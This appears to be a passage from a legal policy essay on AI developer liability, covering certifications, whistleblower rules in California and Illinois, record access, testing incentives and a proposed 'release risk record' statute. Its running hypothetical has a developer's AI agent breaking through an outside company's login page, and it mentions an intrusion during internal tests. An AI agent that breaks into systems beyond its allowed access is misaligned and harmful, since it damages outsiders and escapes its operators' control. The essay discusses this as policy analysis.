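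Signed statements have been required for longer in corporate finance. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive tried on that charge. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy argued that they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A signature proves that an officer made a statement, but prosecutors must still prove that the officer knew it was false.

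Executives can also protect themselves by having each manager certify to the one above, which leaves the person at the top with assurances but no personal knowledge. A better certificate would cover what the officer did, such as reading the test report and questioning the testers. It is much easier to prove that an officer skipped one of these steps than that the officer disbelieved a certified statement.

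Whistleblower protections help prove the same elements of fault. In California and Illinois, large developers must let safety staff report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law anonymously within the company. Developers must share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding any officer accused of wrongdoing. This could help a plaintiff win punitive damages, because the quarterly report would show that a warning had reached the board.

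SB 53 contains nearly the same wording on these procedures as the Illinois law, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) credits Illinois with going beyond California. California gives employees stronger protection against retaliation. If a California employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The 2002 financial law has a similar rule, and in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower relying on it need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The Illinois AI law has no such rule, so a dismissed employee would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

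Both laws protect only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. A developer could post the required notices and run the required hotline while giving few people that responsibility. A contractor would not qualify, and a sales engineer who heard about break-ins from customers might not either. Other state laws may protect them, but they would have to work out which.

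### Whether Orrin could get the records

Because anyone can read the published documents, Orrin can use them to get the facts it needs before it files suit. If an Illinois auditor reported that Halden had skipped a promised intrusion test, Orrin could cite the report in its complaint without needing a leak like the one the Tumbler Ridge families had and xAI lacked.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the redacted information for five years, and Illinois developers must keep the full audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. Both states exempt the government's copies of incident reports, internal risk assessments and staff warnings from public-records laws, so Orrin cannot get them through a public-records request. Neither law mentions civil discovery, so Orrin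 can still ask Halden for its copies that way, subject to the usual limits.

Illinois law entitles the attorney general to the audit report only "with redactions", so the office would need a subpoena or the developer's consent to see the rest. A developer may also prohibit auditors from copying or keeping documents or from taking notes. These restrictions protect secrets, but they may leave the auditor with no working papers for anyone to subpoena.

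A larger gap in both laws is that failure to keep a record is not among the violations that carry penalties. Those violations include failure to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the framework. A developer that destroyed its unredacted audit report would break the Illinois law, but the law's penalty section sets no fine for doing so.

### Why required records might go unwritten

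Requiring companies to keep more records could discourage them from testing if they expect the records to be used against them. Ramakrishnan argues that this risk is unusually high in AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do, whereas regulators can make car and chemical companies test their products.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic, arguing that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. It cites aviation software, where engineers must be able to trace each requirement to its tests. But it warns against superficial compliance. According to research it cites, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

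Their optimism is reasonable for a developer that intends to fix what it finds, but not for one that expects to find a danger too expensive to fix. That developer can run the required test, describe the result too blandly to alarm any reader, and then discuss it frankly by phone. Legislators have tried several remedies in other fields that address different parts of this problem.

**Compulsory testing** stops developers from choosing to stay ignorant. It works best if somebody other than the developer chooses the test. The federal government tests some models before release, but it relies on agreements with the companies. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Making the tests compulsory would require a statute.

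**Protection for test results** would make it safer for developers to be candid. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator may not use those reports to punish them, except when a report concerns an accident or crime. A separate statute bars victims from using the official crash investigators' final report in a damages suit, although they can usually use the investigators' factual findings. Judges have disagreed about whether to protect safety reports that airline staff file with their own companies. A Florida federal court gave such reports limited protection in litigation over a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, but a Kentucky court refused that protection after a 2006 crash in Lexington.

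Barring victims from using AI developers' test reports in lawsuits would go too far. In the earlier example, Halden expected to pay $15 million if it never tested a dangerous agent, $20 million if it tested and fixed the agent, and $40 million if it tested the agent and ignored the result. If victims could not use the test report, ignoring the result would cost $15 million too. This would remove Halden's legal reason to avoid the test, but also its legal reason to fix the agent.

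How long the protection lasts should therefore depend on how the developer responds to the analysis. A statute could shield the staff's written analysis for 60 days, and permanently if the developer fixed the problem or delayed the release within that time. It should never shield the raw results. Federal law similarly lets hospitals keep their analysis of a medical error confidential, but not the patient's medical record.

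**Credit for disclosure** rewards a company for reporting its own violations. The Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the penalty if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. This works where fines are the main threat. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so waiving one would hardly influence a developer facing $40 million in expected damages, and an agency cannot waive the damages owed to a victim.

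**Higher damages for failing to investigate** would apply to that larger sum. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider them when a developer wrongfully injures someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose such incidents, or had not hired independent investigators. If damages rose by 50 percent, Halden would expect to pay $22.5 million if it didn't test the agent, so testing and fixing it would be cheaper as long as the test cost less than $2.5 million. After a catastrophe, Ramakrishnan would also consider making directors and officers personally liable if the company had hired no outside auditors. He doubts that these measures can fully overcome the incentive not to investigate, and concludes that independent parties need legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

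**An inference from missing records** seems the most promising of these for ordinary lawsuits. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers sued for unpaid wages, but their employer had not kept the records of working hours that federal law required. The Supreme Court let the workers prove their hours by reasonable inference, and the employer then had to disprove the estimate. The workers did not have to show that the employer had destroyed records on purpose, whereas a party seeking an adverse inference over lost electronic evidence in an ordinary federal case must show intent.

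If the same rule for AI raised Halden's chance of losing from 0.3 to 0.6 when it hadn't tested its model, skipping the tests would cost it an expected $30 million. The rule wouldn't prevent a developer from writing a bland report, so it works best alongside outside testers who write their own.

### Privacy, security and cost

Storing logs is the cheapest part of these duties. Suppose each of the agent's ten million tasks a year produces 5 megabytes of logs, and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month. Keeping three years of logs would cost about $36,000 a year, far less than the $1 million login block. Reading the logs, paying auditors and having lawyers redact reports cost more. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford these duties, but many companies that retrain downloaded models could not.

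Privacy is a stronger objection, because agent logs contain customers' messages, passwords and files, and almost none of those customers will ever be involved in a lawsuit. Legislators could reduce the intrusion by setting different retention periods for different records. Records of tool calls, model versions and safeguard settings prove most of what a victim needs, so a developer could keep those for three years, which is how long Californians have to sue over damaged property. It could delete the text of conversations much sooner unless an alert or complaint had flagged them. Some evidence would be lost, particularly in cases like *Raine*, where the conversation itself is the alleged cause of harm.

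Preserved evidence can also attract thieves. Halden's logs would show how its agent broke through Orrin's login page, and a thief could use that information against any other site with the same flaw. Developers also need to guard preserved copies of old models, especially those they withdrew because they were dangerous. For the most sensitive records, a developer could keep the only copy and give the state a hash of it, which would let the state detect later changes without holding the records themselves.

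### Redrafting "knew or should have known"

Many liability rules ask whether a company "knew or should have known of an unreasonable risk". Orrin can prove this only by reconstructing what Halden's staff learned and what a careful company would have learned. A legislature could replace those words with the following duty:

1. At least seven days before a large frontier developer releases a model, or first runs it with access to outside networks, it must complete a release risk record.
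2. The record must identify the version and settings tested, give the results, and list every risk of serious harm to outsiders that staff or testers have reported. For each risk, it must state which precautions the developer considered, what they would cost, and why the developer adopted or rejected them.
3. The chief safety officer, who must have authority to stop the release, must sign the record after reading it and asking the testers whether it is complete.
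4. The developer must send a hash of the record to the attorney general on the day of signing. It must keep the record and the test results while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.
5. If the model harms an outsider and the developer cannot produce a complete record that matches the hash, the court must presume that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The developer may rebut either presumption.
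6. A complete record does not by itself prove reasonable care.

The first paragraph mentions outside networks to cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The fifth paragraph covers causation as well as breach because Halden could otherwise still win on causation. It also makes the presumption part of the liability rule. Federal courts generally apply state presumptions to state-law claims, but if the clause looked like a punishment for losing data, Halden could argue that the federal rule on lost electronic evidence overrides it.

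If Halden had no record, Orrin would win unless Halden could prove that it had been careful or that care would have made no difference. If the record listed break-ins and gave a reason for rejecting the login block, Orrin would still have to prove that the reason was bad, but Orrin would have the cost estimate, the test results and the name of the person to question.

The redraft's biggest loss is that it no longer covers dangers that a developer "should have known" about but didn't notice. If no tester had sent the agent to a login page and no employee had raised the possibility of break-ins, Halden could sign a complete and honest record that never mentioned them. Legislators could add a list of compulsory tests, but the list would soon be out of date.

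The old wording also applies to a danger that appears months after release, to a small company that retrains a downloaded model, and to any kind of unreasonable risk, while the redraft covers only one moment and one class of developer. The redraft would also make some careful companies pay for losing a file, and lawyers would argue over what "complete" means. Staff might stop reporting risks informally once every report had to go into a document that a jury could read.

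A legislature could avoid some of these losses by keeping the old clause alongside the new one. Orrin could then sue under both, but if the developer had a complete record, Orrin would again have to prove what a careful company would have discovered.
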